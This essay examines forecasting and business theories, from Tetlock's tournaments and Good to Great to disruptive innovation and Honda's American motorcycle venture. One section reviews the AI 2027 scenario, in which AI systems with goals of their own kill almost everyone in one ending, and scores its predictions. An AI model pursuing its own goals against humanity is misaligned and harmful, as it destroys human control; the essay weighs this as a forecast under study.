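The advice to "consider more stories" therefore has limits. Another story can draw a manager's attention to a risk, but a manager who has just spent an hour on it will probably overestimate how likely it is. It is safer to write down the probability of the whole outcome before describing the ways it could happen. If the furniture firm's managers first agree that they have a 30% chance of losing their largest customer, then five vivid accounts of how they could lose it have to share that 30%. They can still raise the total, but they should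 be able to say what they learned that justifies it.

Tetlock's experts did badly when they imagined futures, for which there was no evidence yet. This doesn't show that people would do equally badly when comparing several explanations of a past event, because they can check those explanations against the facts.

### What the Good Judgment tournaments changed

Tetlock's first study left the impression that political forecasting was nearly hopeless. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a much larger set of tournaments to see whether anyone could do better. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group spent four years estimating the probabilities of hundreds of events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers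 ranked them by Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

The project showed that some people are consistently good at forecasting and that others can improve. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 70% of the best forecasters in one year were still among the best the next year, so most of them hadn't just been lucky. They also report that a tutorial of about an hour, which taught people to start from base rates, among other things, improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Because the researchers chose at random who received the tutorial, this result is better evidence than the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, and it shows that people can learn at least some useful habits.

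Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list four ways to make forecasts of one-off political events more accurate: finding better forecasters, training and organising them well, combining their forecasts statistically, and letting them use finer scales. The last suggests a weakness in the earlier study, where experts had only ten points to divide up, so they couldn't distinguish a 3% chance from an 8% one.

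The tournaments can't settle whether hedgehogs are better at foreseeing rare, large changes. The questions covered periods of one month to one year, and the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. This left out most of the events that hedgehogs say they can predict.

### AI 2027, a forecast written as one story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years of artificial intelligence. In it, the AI systems of an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, learn to do nearly all of its programming by early 2027. China steals the most advanced system. OpenBrain's systems then speed up research on their own successors, and by the end of the year the newest ones are far more capable than people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of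 their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

The story is a useful test case because it is vivid and makes many dated claims. Its authors wrote it this way because they thought most claims about the future of AI were too vague to check, and that a specific story would let people see years later who had been right. They also wanted critics to respond with stories of their own. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that readers also find a story more real than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it.

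Lifland said that while writing the story, he and his co-authors tried to write a happy ending in which the world took a long time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a realistic way for governments to agree to wait. In the ending they published, a pause of a few months is enough, which they regard as lucky.

The main objection is that readers will mistake a vivid story for a probable one. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares AI 2027 to the Linda problem and complains that it includes no serious analysis of other scenarios. He also argues that it depends on a long series of unlikely events. If there were eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, the probability of the whole story would be about 4 in 100 billion.

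Marcus is right that the complete story must be less likely than any of its parts, but this calculation greatly exaggerates the problem. The events aren't independent, because an AI system that is excellent at research makes the next advance more likely. If each of the eight events had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 17% chance. AI could also transform the world by some other route even if this story were wrong.

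In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more precise objection to the dates. He points out that *AI 2027* builds its story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step. People who plan a building project this way usually finish late, because some delay is likely even when each particular delay is unlikely.

In a reply to critics, the AI Futures Project accepts that a story made of the likeliest events, like its scenario *AI 2027*, leaves out disruptions that are unlikely individually but likely taken together. It gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. For this reason, the group expected the real events to come later than those in the story. It thought 2027 was the single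 most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all intellectual work. But when the scenario was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland gave it a 50% chance by 2031.

Many readers missed this distinction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several news articles that wrongly reported that the authors had been confident about 2027. A story called *AI 2027* was likely to give that impression, and the authors added a correction to the introduction in November 2025.

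*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* is the AI Futures Project's fullest answer to the problem of vividness. The group concedes that a story can't easily show which of its parts are near-certain and which are guesses, and that people who write one may come to think it more likely than it is. It recommends writing several different scenarios. Tetlock's exercise suggests that this could make several futures seem too likely, unless the writers also give probabilities that add up to 1. The group publishes probabilities for when AI will reach various levels of capability, but far more people read the story.

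Since then, the authors have scored their own predictions three times, with different results:

| Date | How reality compared with the story |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | About 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, on one measure |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) covers 15 numerical predictions as well as the scenario's plot. By the middle of 2025, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with a predicted lead of three to nine months.

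In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that the story's account of early 2026, when AI took over much of the work of programming, had been very accurate. Its account of the middle of the year was mostly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the public had paid less attention to AI than the authors expected, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it.

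The November result came from a different kind of evidence. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story had placed five months later. METR's estimate covers only one company and is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any overall increase in pace between 1.3 and 3 times.

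Kokotajlo and Lifland first moved their forecasts later as the evidence came in. By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his 50% date for AI that matches top experts from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland had moved his from 2031 to 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier, because AI had improved at programming faster than the three forecasters had expected. In the latest update, from November, all the forecasters thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. They gave AI a 35–65% chance of being able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

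They were willing to revise their forecasts in both directions, which Tetlock's hedgehogs rarely did, but the revisions didn't always help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their statistical model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they calculated in November. The original story was closer to the November figure than the model they had built to improve on it.

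So far, the predictions in AI 2027 that can be scored are mostly about how quickly AI improves. Its predictions about what happens when AI becomes more capable than people can't be scored yet, and its two endings are the same until late 2027. Every prediction that has come true therefore supports the ending in which people keep control as much as the one in which they die.

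## What happened when famous business theories were checked

Tetlock's experts forecast worse if they relied on one big idea, but Jim Collins recommends having one in his best-selling management book *Good to Great* (2001). He uses the same fable of the fox and the hedgehog to argue that outstanding companies are hedgehogs. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, these companies choose a narrow focus and pursue it with great discipline, while fox-like companies scatter their attention.

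Both could be right, because a firm can make only desks while its managers consider many explanations for a fall in sales. But Tetlock collected forecasts and waited to see what happened, whereas Jim Collins picked companies that had already succeeded and looked back for what they had in common. Several other famous business books use Collins's method. Researchers have since checked what became of the companies in these books, and whether a well-known theory of business failure fits its own examples.

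### The halo effect

People who know that a company is successful tend to think well of everything about it. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls this the *halo effect*, a term from psychology for the habit of judging specific qualities from a general impression. When profits rise, observers infer that the company has a clever strategy, a visionary leader and a healthy culture, and they infer the opposite when profits fall, even if the company is doing the same things as before. The causes they give for a company's success are therefore partly inferred from the success itself.

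Cisco Systems, which makes networking equipment, was a favourite of the business press during the Internet boom. *Wired* described its staff as "shiny, happy people", and *BusinessWeek* credited its success to its chief executive's "seemingly flawless management". Then its share price fell from $80 in April 2000 to $14 a year later, and *Fortune* declared that "Cisco made its own mess". Rosenzweig describes how opinions of the company changed:

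| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Brilliant | Flawed |
| Buying other companies | Superbly managed | Sloppy |
| Customers | Intense focus on them | Poor relations with them |

Rosenzweig argues that Cisco itself had hardly changed. The press coverage can't establish this, because the crash might have exposed weaknesses that rapid growth had hidden. If a company always expects orders to rise, for example, nobody will notice its bad forecasting until orders fall.

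In an experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had done well on a task and others that they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members who were told their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change. Even though they had taken part in the task, they inferred the causes of their performance from the result they were given.

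The halo effect is a serious problem for anyone who studies success by reading about it. Jim Collins's team read more than 6,000 articles for *Good to Great* and interviewed managers about events years earlier. The journalists and managers mostly knew which companies had done well, so their errors were biased in the same direction. Reading more articles wouldn't remove this bias, though it would tend to cancel out random errors.

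Some criticisms can fit almost any failure. Dell, the computer maker, topped *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies in 2005. By 2007 it was in trouble, and commentators blamed complacency. Rosenzweig argues that Dell was hardly complacent, since it had been expanding into printers, storage and televisions. He adds that if it had moved into software and failed, the same commentators would have accused it of arrogance.

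His own explanation is that Dell's rivals improved. A company's success depends on how it compares with its competitors, so it can get better and still lose. The American retailer Kmart improved its purchasing and stock control during the 1990s, but Wal-Mart and Target improved theirs faster, and Kmart went bankrupt in 2002. A researcher who looked only inside Kmart would have had trouble explaining the bankruptcy.

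Strategy and culture may still matter. Good management presumably does raise profits, so some of the praise for successful companies must be accurate. To find out how much, researchers need either measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how quickly a company sells its inventory, or opinions from people who don't yet know the company's results.

### Studying only the winners

*In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman of the consultancy McKinsey, has a more basic flaw. Peters and Waterman picked 43 companies with outstanding records and found eight shared habits, including a bias for action and staying close to customers, but they didn't check whether unsuccessful companies had the same habits.

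Suppose 100 furniture makers each spend all their money on one new range. Ten become market leaders and 70 go bankrupt. Another 100 spread their money over several ranges, and two become market leaders while five go bankrupt. An author who interviews the 12 leaders will find that ten of them bet everything on one range, and may conclude that boldness leads to success. A reader who follows this advice has a 70% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 5% for one who spreads the money.

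This error is called *selection on success*. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras knew about it when they wrote *Built to Last* (1994), and joked that a study of successful companies might find that they all have buildings. So they paired each of their 18 "visionary" companies with a less successful one in the same industry. This was an improvement, but it didn't address the halo effect. If people describe more successful companies in more flattering terms, the comparison will show differences in culture and leadership even where there are none.

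Companies chosen for extreme results will also tend to look more ordinary afterwards, because of *regression to the mean*. Extreme results usually owe something to luck, and luck doesn't reliably last. If the correlation between firms' profits in one period and the next is known, the expected later result is

average + correlation × (earlier result − average)

Suppose furniture makers earn an average profit of 6% on sales and the correlation between one five-year period and the next is 0.4. A group that earned 16% in the first period should average 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10% in the next, and a group that lost 4% should average a 2% profit. The best firms will seem to have become less capable and the worst will seem to have improved, even if neither group changed anything.

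### What became of the excellent companies

Michelle Clayman, an investment manager, tested this on the companies from Peters and Waterman's book. Clayman (1987), in an article also called *In Search of Excellence*, followed 29 of them for the five years after their selection. She compared them with 39 "unexcellent" companies, chosen because they had ranked in the bottom third on all of the same financial measures.

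| Group average | Excellent, 1976–80 | Excellent, 1981–85 | Unexcellent, 1976–80 | Unexcellent, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in assets | 21.8% | 10.7% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Return on capital | 16.0% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Profit as a share of sales | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Market value ÷ value in the accounts | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Growth slowed at 25 of the 29 excellent companies, and return on capital fell at 24. Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made the unexcellent companies more profitable, but about half of them became less profitable. Business conditions had therefore probably got worse for everyone. The "widespread improvement" that Clayman described among the unexcellent companies was mainly in how highly investors valued them.

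The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than the decline. The excellent companies' lead in growth shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. Their lead in return on capital shrank from about 11 points to 7, excluding Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker in the unexcellent group whose enormous losses distort the average. They were still much better companies than the ones at the bottom, as Clayman acknowledged, but by a smaller margin than their earlier records suggested.

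Equal investments in the shares of all 29 excellent companies would have beaten the stock market by 1.1% a year, while equal investments in the 39 unexcellent ones would have beaten it by 12.4%. Clayman attributes this to investors having expected too much of the first group and too little of the second. But single companies had a large effect on both results. Based on her figures, the unexcellent group's margin would have been about 6.7% without the toy maker Hasbro, whose shares returned more than 33 times the original investment. Without Wal-Mart, the excellent group would have trailed the market by more than 1% a year.

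Her choice of companies also involved some selection on success. She picked the unexcellent ones from firms still in the S&P 500 index of large American companies at the time of the study, which excluded any that had gone bankrupt. She thought this was a minor problem because many other firms had left the index through takeovers.

In *Excellence Revisited*, Clayman (1994) repeated the exercise for 1988 to 1992. The good companies' finances again got worse and the bad companies' finances improved, but this time the good companies' shares did better. The results therefore supported regression in the companies' finances, but not the advice to buy shares in bad companies.

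Over longer periods, the companies in these books did about as well as others. In McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?*, the consultant Chris Bradley followed the companies from *In Search of Excellence* and *Built to Last* for 20 years and those from *Good to Great* for 15. The odds that one of them would beat the market were 52 to 48. As a group they beat the market, but almost all of the margin came from Wal-Mart, Intel and the cigarette maker Philip Morris.

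### From good to average

For *Good to Great*, Jim Collins started with 1,435 large companies and looked for those whose shares had performed about as well as the market for 15 years and then much better for another 15. He found 11. If luck alone produced this pattern in one company out of 130, a search this large would find about 11.

Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt (2008) also objected to how Jim Collins had dated the change from good to great. He chose each company's starting month after seeing its results, like the adviser in Barron and Fries's experiment who moves the date of a new chief executive's arrival. Resnick and Smunt then examined the companies' share performance in later periods, and they report in Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book* that only one of the 11 was still superior by Collins's own measure, and none was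 after they adjusted for risk.

Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck (2008) reached a similar conclusion, that the 11 companies may be good but aren't great. The economist Peter Klein (2008), in a blog post also called *Good to Great*, quotes their finding that the companies ranked 202nd on average among the 500 in *Fortune*'s 2006 list. The companies' long-term share returns were not significantly different from those of the average company in the S&P 500. When the researchers' university, the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, announced the paper, it noted that one of the 11, the electronics retailer Circuit City, had just filed for bankruptcy.

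Jim Collins used share returns to define greatness, so it is fair to use them to check whether greatness lasted. They are a demanding test, though. If investors already know that a company is excellent, they will have bid up its shares, and it can stay excellent without beating the market.

A commenter on Klein's post raised a better objection, that the companies might have stopped following the principles. Klein replied that Jim Collins had chosen the companies for their results, not their practices, and that the new studies only repeated his approach for a different period. His reply is a good defence of the studies, but it also means they only remove the evidence that the principles cause success, without showing that the principles don't work. To test whether they work, researchers would have to pick companies by their practices before the results were known, and include some that didn't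 follow the principles.

### Disruptive innovation and Intel's cheap chip

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that well-run companies can lose their markets because they do what good managers should, such as listening to their best customers. In his theory of *disruptive innovation*, newcomers first offer something simpler and cheaper to customers the market leaders don't much want, then improve it until it satisfies the leaders' main customers too.

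Steel was one of his main examples. Small, efficient steelworks called minimills began by making reinforcing bars for concrete. These bars earned so little that the big steelmakers hardly minded losing the business. The minimills then moved on to more profitable kinds of steel.

The theory's critics Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh broke it down into four elements:

1. The established companies are steadily improving their products.
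2. The improvements overshoot, giving customers more than they need.
3. The established companies could respond to the newcomer, but don't.
4. They flounder as a result.

Managers can easily turn this into a plan. If a cheap rival appears at the bottom of the market, they should treat it as a threat and launch a cheap product of their own, preferably in a separate division that doesn't have to please the company's best customers.

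Intel seems to have acted on this. By Christensen's account, Intel's head, Andrew Grove, gave him ten minutes to explain what the theory meant for the company, but Christensen insisted on describing the steel industry first. Grove later called their meeting the main reason Intel launched the Celeron, a cheap chip for basic computers, in 1998. Within a year it had 35% of the market, according to IMD's *Happy 50th birthday Intel, you look a lot like the next Kodak*. Landley's investment column *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1999) repeats a slightly different version from *Forbes*, in which Grove got the idea from reading Christensen's book.

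Either way, a story about steel helped Intel decide to launch a cheap chip, and the chip sold well. This is good evidence that the theory can get people to act, but weaker evidence that it is true, because Intel might have launched a cheap chip anyway, and the chip might have sold well for other reasons. Knowing the theory also didn't protect Intel for long. The company later failed in smartphones, where more than 95% of devices came to use designs based on those of ARM, a much smaller company.

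### A historian's objections

In *The Disruption Machine*, a *New Yorker* article, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore (2014) re-examined Christensen's main examples: disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel. Slate (2014) found this the most compelling part of her critique because in each industry she found facts that didn't fit his tidy account. For example, Seagate was his model of a disk-drive maker overtaken by newcomers, but it was still a leader in the industry.

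Michael Raynor, who wrote the sequel to *The Innovator's Dilemma* with Christensen, answered her in detail. Raynor, in *Of waves and ripples*, discusses three of her objections:

| Lepore's objection | Raynor's reply |
|---|---|
| Christensen counted a disk-drive maker as a success if its yearly revenue ever reached $50 million, even if it soon collapsed | Any definition of success is arbitrary, and she doesn't show that another would change the results |
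| Kmart was supposed to be a successful disruptor, but it later did badly | It grew for decades, and no company succeeds forever |
| US Steel is still the largest American steelmaker | The minimill company Nucor grew from $21 million in revenue in 1966 to $19.4 billion in 2012, slightly more than US Steel |

Raynor is convincing about Kmart and Nucor, since a company can disrupt an industry and later decline, and another can lose its dominance without disappearing. But he also says that disruption doesn't require established companies to fail, and that it's a theory of how newcomers succeed. In their book, he and Christensen had written that disruptors are "on a path that will ultimately crush the incumbents". If the theory now allows incumbents to survive, far fewer outcomes would count against it.

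Nucor's growth has another possible explanation. The big steelmakers had promised their workers expensive pensions and health care while trade laws protected the companies from foreign competition. When the protection ended, a shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees. If these obligations ruined the big steelmakers, starting a minimill division might not have saved them.

Christensen responded to his critics partly by insisting on a narrower definition. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) argue that the theory is a powerful tool for predicting which newcomers will succeed, but that people have widely misunderstood it. Their best-known example is the taxi company Uber. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016), Christensen thinks Uber isn't disruptive, though many people call it that. A disruptor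 has to begin with customers whom established companies neglect or who weren't buying at all, and Uber began largely with people who already took taxis.

A narrow definition makes a theory easier to test if its supporters apply it before they know the outcome. Christensen didn't always do this. In 2007 he predicted that the iPhone would fail. After it succeeded, he said it was disruptive after all, but to personal computers rather than other phones (King, 2017, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*).

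Christensen made other predictions that failed. In 1995, he and Joseph Bower warned disk-drive makers that they were ignoring a new 1.8-inch drive. When an executive at one of the companies disagreed in print, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The executive turned out to be right, and companies no longer make 1.8-inch drives. But Christensen's critics picked these examples, so the examples can't show how often his predictions were wrong. Measuring that would require a complete list of his predictions, scored the way Tetlock scored his experts' predictions.

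### Asking experts about the theory's own cases

Earlier statistical studies had found little support for Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. Christensen objected that their measures were too crude and that detailed case histories would be a better test. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) followed this suggestion in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They collected all 77 examples of disruption from his first two books and questioned 79 people who knew the industries. Most were academics, and the rest included financial analysts, people who had written industry histories and people who had worked in the industries. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't mention the theory until the end of each interview.

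| Element | Cases in which experts confirmed it | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| They overshot what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| They could have responded | 47 | 61% |
| They floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The seven included Amazon's online bookselling and the business software company Salesforce. Seven isn't many more than the four or five cases that would have all the elements if the elements were unrelated.

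Some of the other cases fit the theory very badly. Christensen and Raynor wrote that the big meatpackers of the 1880s disrupted local butchers, but the butchers hadn't been improving anything and had used the same tools for decades. A doctor who was asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before keyhole surgery arrived wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" Post offices could hardly have protected themselves from email by offering it, because their managers had little control over prices or working practices.

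King and Baatartogtokh gave the theory several advantages. They used cases that Christensen and Raynor had chosen, presumably as examples that fitted it. When experts disagreed about an element of the theory, the researchers counted it as confirmed. They also counted a company as "floundering" if it had only lost a significant share of the market. Even so, more than a third of the established companies hadn't floundered. Some department stores, for example, had continued alongside the catalogue sellers that were supposed to have disrupted them.

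*Debating Disruptive Innovation* collects replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objects that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. That is a reasonable concern about any single case, since many had only one expert. But the experts would have to be wrong about more than 30 cases for even half of them to fit the theory, and random mistakes would also make some cases seem to fit when they didn't.

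A shared misunderstanding could distort the results more. The survey asked whether products had been improving faster than "most customers" could absorb. This wording could miss a market where only the least demanding customers had more than they needed, and those customers are the most likely to buy a cheap alternative. The 22% figure for overshoot may therefore be too low.

### Whether a theory has to fit in every part

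The economist Joshua Gans thinks requiring all four elements is too strict. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he argues that the first is only a condition for the theory to apply, so the 24 cases without it should be set aside. He considers overshoot a side issue, because a company could give its customers exactly what they want and still lose them to a newcomer. His main test is whether well-run companies suffered a setback they didn't recover from.

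Baatartogtokh replied that the theory's elements depend on each other. Overshoot explains why customers would accept an inferior product and why the established company doesn't see the threat coming. Without overshoot, all that is left of the theory is the claim that newcomers sometimes beat big companies, which people already knew.

How many elements a theory needs depends on its use. A historian can leave out overshoot and still give a useful account of Amazon, but a manager deciding which of many small rivals to worry about needs it, because it is the theory's main warning sign. The third element matters just as much for the advice to fight back, which makes sense only if the company is able to, and the experts doubted this in 30 of the 77 cases.

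Gans's test also wouldn't solve the problem of selection on success. Christensen and Raynor collected cases in which they thought newcomers had won, so even if every established company in those cases had floundered, this wouldn't show how often a cheap newcomer wins. To find that out, researchers would have to include newcomers that failed, such as a start-up with a camera the size of a credit card, which hoped the big manufacturers would ignore it. One manufacturer noticed, brought out a better camera and drove the start-up from the market.

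Sometimes newcomers win simply because there are more of them. If five established companies and 95 start-ups try to sell something new online, and each has the same chance of finding the best way to do it, a start-up will win 95% of the time, even if every established company saw the threat. King and Baatartogtokh think that such a rush of competitors was a factor in at least 30% of the cases, and that in at least 40% conditions changed in favour of very large businesses, as when railways let a few meatpackers supply the whole country. But they drew these explanations from the interviews afterwards and call them rough patterns, so the explanations have been tested less than Christensen's theory.

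Several experts did describe managers who had overlooked a threat, and King and Baatartogtokh still think the theory is useful as a warning against this, though not as a prediction of what will usually happen.

### Whether managers who used the theories did worse

These studies show that the theories describe their own examples badly. None of the studies compared managers who used the theories with similar managers who didn't, so they don't show that using the theories led to worse decisions.

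Individual cases give mixed evidence. Intel used Christensen's theory and sold a lot of cheap chips. Kodak, which made photographic film, consulted Christensen about the threat from digital cameras, and he praised how it carried out its plan. For a time Kodak was the largest seller of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, but it still went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and prospered.

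King presents Kodak as a warning against applying the theory too widely. Kodak followed the theory's advice and won customers in the new market, but still failed because digital cameras earned far less than film. However, Kodak might have failed under any strategy, just as Intel might have succeeded under any strategy, so neither case is enough on its own to judge the theory.

A theory can also help people plan even if its evidence is poor. Before he criticised *Good to Great*, Smunt used it to structure strategy discussions at his business school. He said the book "definitely had a positive impact on our planning process". He and some colleagues began to wonder during those discussions whether the great companies would stay great.

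## Two business histories: Honda motorcycles and Internet traffic

Management writers have used Honda's motorcycle business in the United States as evidence for theories that contradict each other. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) reports that Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles there in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965, and had 43% of the market by 1974. Writers don't dispute the sales figures, but they disagree about whether Honda planned its success or succeeded by accident. A manager who wanted to copy Honda would do very different things depending on who is right.

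The claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days is a simpler case, because anyone could have tested it with a calculator. Executives, officials and investors still repeated it for years.

### Honda's success as a plan

British manufacturers' share of the American motorcycle market fell from 11% to 1% between 1968 and 1974, while the market more than doubled. The British government hired the Boston Consulting Group to find out why. In *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975), BCG concluded that Japanese companies could make each motorcycle more cheaply because they made far more of them.

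The consultancy, BCG, relied on the *experience curve*, which links the cost of a product to the total number a company has ever made. Suppose each doubling of that total cuts the cost of a motorcycle by 20%. A company that has made eight times as many as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its cost is 0.8³, or 51%, of the rival's. It can charge a price at which the rival loses money, win more customers, and get even further ahead.

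In BCG's account, Honda first built huge volumes of small motorcycles in Japan, then used its low costs to enter the American market. It moved on to larger machines, and the British gave up each type of motorcycle as soon as it became unprofitable. BCG attributed all this to a deliberate emphasis on sales volume. A Harvard Business School case study based on BCG's report added detail and made Honda's success sound even more planned.

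Mair (1999) points out in *Learning from Japan* that BCG had no figures for Honda's costs. BCG plotted prices against total output and treated the falling prices as a guide to costs. But the same pattern would appear if Honda had first found cheaper ways to make motorcycles and the lower prices had then attracted customers. Mair cites evidence that this is partly what happened in Japan in the late 1950s, when Honda cut its costs for a time without making any more motorcycles. Higher volume probably did lower costs later on, but lower costs also increased volume by allowing Honda to reduce its prices.

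The report was the deciding factor in the government's refusal to give more aid to the manufacturer Norton Villiers Triumph, according to Classic Bike Hub's *Boston Consulting Group’s Report*.

### Honda's success as an accident

Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, thought BCG's account was too neat. He interviewed the managers who had opened Honda's American business in 1959 and published their version in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who had been in charge, said they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Kawashima had suggested aiming for 10% of American motorcycle imports within several years. His boss in Japan, Takeo Fujisawa, approved a budget of $1 million without discussing profits or deadlines.

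The managers arrived in Los Angeles with about 300 motorcycles. A quarter were Super Cubs, which had a small 50cc engine, and the rest were larger models that they expected to sell better. By the spring of 1960, about 40 dealers were selling 100 motorcycles a month, most of them large. Then customers began reporting oil leaks and broken clutches. Americans rode the machines harder than Honda's designers had expected. Kawashima recalled the faulty models, which left him with the Super Cub. Few motorcycle dealers wanted it, but sports and hardware shops were willing to try it, and sales rose quickly.

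Honda introduced its famous advertising slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", only in 1963, after sales of the Super Cub had begun to rise rapidly. Kawashima had initially preferred a different campaign, and his director of sales had to persuade him to accept this one.

Pascale concluded that Honda succeeded because its managers noticed what customers wanted and quickly changed course. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, made this version famous. He wrote in 1987 that Honda's managers "made almost every conceivable mistake" until they learned from the market what to do. He admitted in the same article that this was overstated, but the admission was much less memorable.

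Other writers made the accident even more dramatic. In one version, the managers had brought Super Cubs only for their own use, and asked for more from Japan after a representative of the retailer Sears noticed them. This can't be right if a quarter of the motorcycles they had come to sell were Super Cubs.

### The argument in 1996

*The "Honda Effect" Revisited* (Mintzberg, 1996), in *California Management Review*, collected old and new writings on the dispute. Mintzberg argued that BCG had misled managers by guessing how Honda arrived at its strategy instead of asking. In his view, anyone who read BCG's report would think the way to succeed was to sit in an office analysing competitors. He had argued earlier that a proper planning process would have ruled out selling small motorcycles in America from the start. He wanted managers to spend time where the market could surprise them, not to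 try things at random.

Michael Goold, who had worked on the BCG report, replied that it was meant to tell the government whether the British industry could be saved, not to explain how Honda had formed its strategy. He added that companies close to bankruptcy couldn't afford to launch several new models and see which one sold. He acknowledged that BCG hadn't found a workable answer either. He thought analysis was useful for testing a strategy but not for thinking of one.

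Mintzberg also criticized BCG because the British industry declined further after the report. Mair rightly objects that this shows very little. The industry was already collapsing when the government asked for help, so it might have kept declining whether the advice was good or bad.

Richard Rumelt, who had written a teaching case based on the BCG report, thought that a superior product was Honda's main advantage. He also noted that BCG's data couldn't prove that Honda intended what happened, and that Pascale's interviews couldn't rule out a coherent logic behind the company's expansion between 1960 and 1980. Pascale argued in his own contribution that Honda's real significance was its flexible organisation.

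The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they mostly cover different periods. Pascale's interviews mainly cover Honda's first few years in America. BCG mostly explained how British companies lost the market for larger motorcycles in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and discussed Honda's arrival in only two short passages. Honda could have found its first American customers partly by luck and then beaten the British on cost.

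### Why the accident is also too simple

The Super Cub's success in America looks less accidental given what Honda had already done in Japan. Honda had been selling the Super Cub there since 1958, with great success, and had sold an earlier small model through bicycle shops, bypassing the usual motorcycle dealers. Mair concludes that Honda's managers had to discover that America was more like Japan than they had thought, rather than invent a new strategy for an unfamiliar market.

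The decision to go to America also came from the top. Fujisawa chose it over the objections of managers who wanted to concentrate on Europe and Asia. Mair cites a history of the company in which Fujisawa intended the Super Cub to be important in America from the outset. But the managers Pascale interviewed recalled that head office had expected the larger models to do well. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and people at a successful company may remember having planned more, or less, than they did.

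The story also changes if it continues for a few more years. In 1966, Honda's monthly sales in America fell from an average of 20,000 to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000. The company was left with 300,000 unsold motorcycles. Fujisawa blamed Honda's complacency in not updating the Super Cub's design. Sales recovered in the late 1960s because of larger motorcycles, which the managers had wanted to sell in the first place. A writer who stops in 1965 can conclude that the managers were wrong about large motorcycles, although by 1970 they seemed to have been right too early.

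Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron offer a further explanation. They interviewed Takayuki Kobayashi, the last surviving member of the original American team, and obtained 1998 recordings of Kawashima. They focused on decisions that neither orders from Japan nor simple opportunism could explain. In 1960, for example, the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half as many motorcycles as Honda sold in America that year. Kawashima turned the offer down without consulting Fujisawa. Some years later he began demanding payment before delivery, although this angered dealers.

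Fujisawa had done much the same in Japan. He had dropped a large and profitable customer because he didn't want Honda to depend on that customer's production plans, and he had demanded advance payment from bicycle shops. So Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron argue that Kawashima did what he thought his old boss would have done, rather than following a plan from head office or acting by accident.

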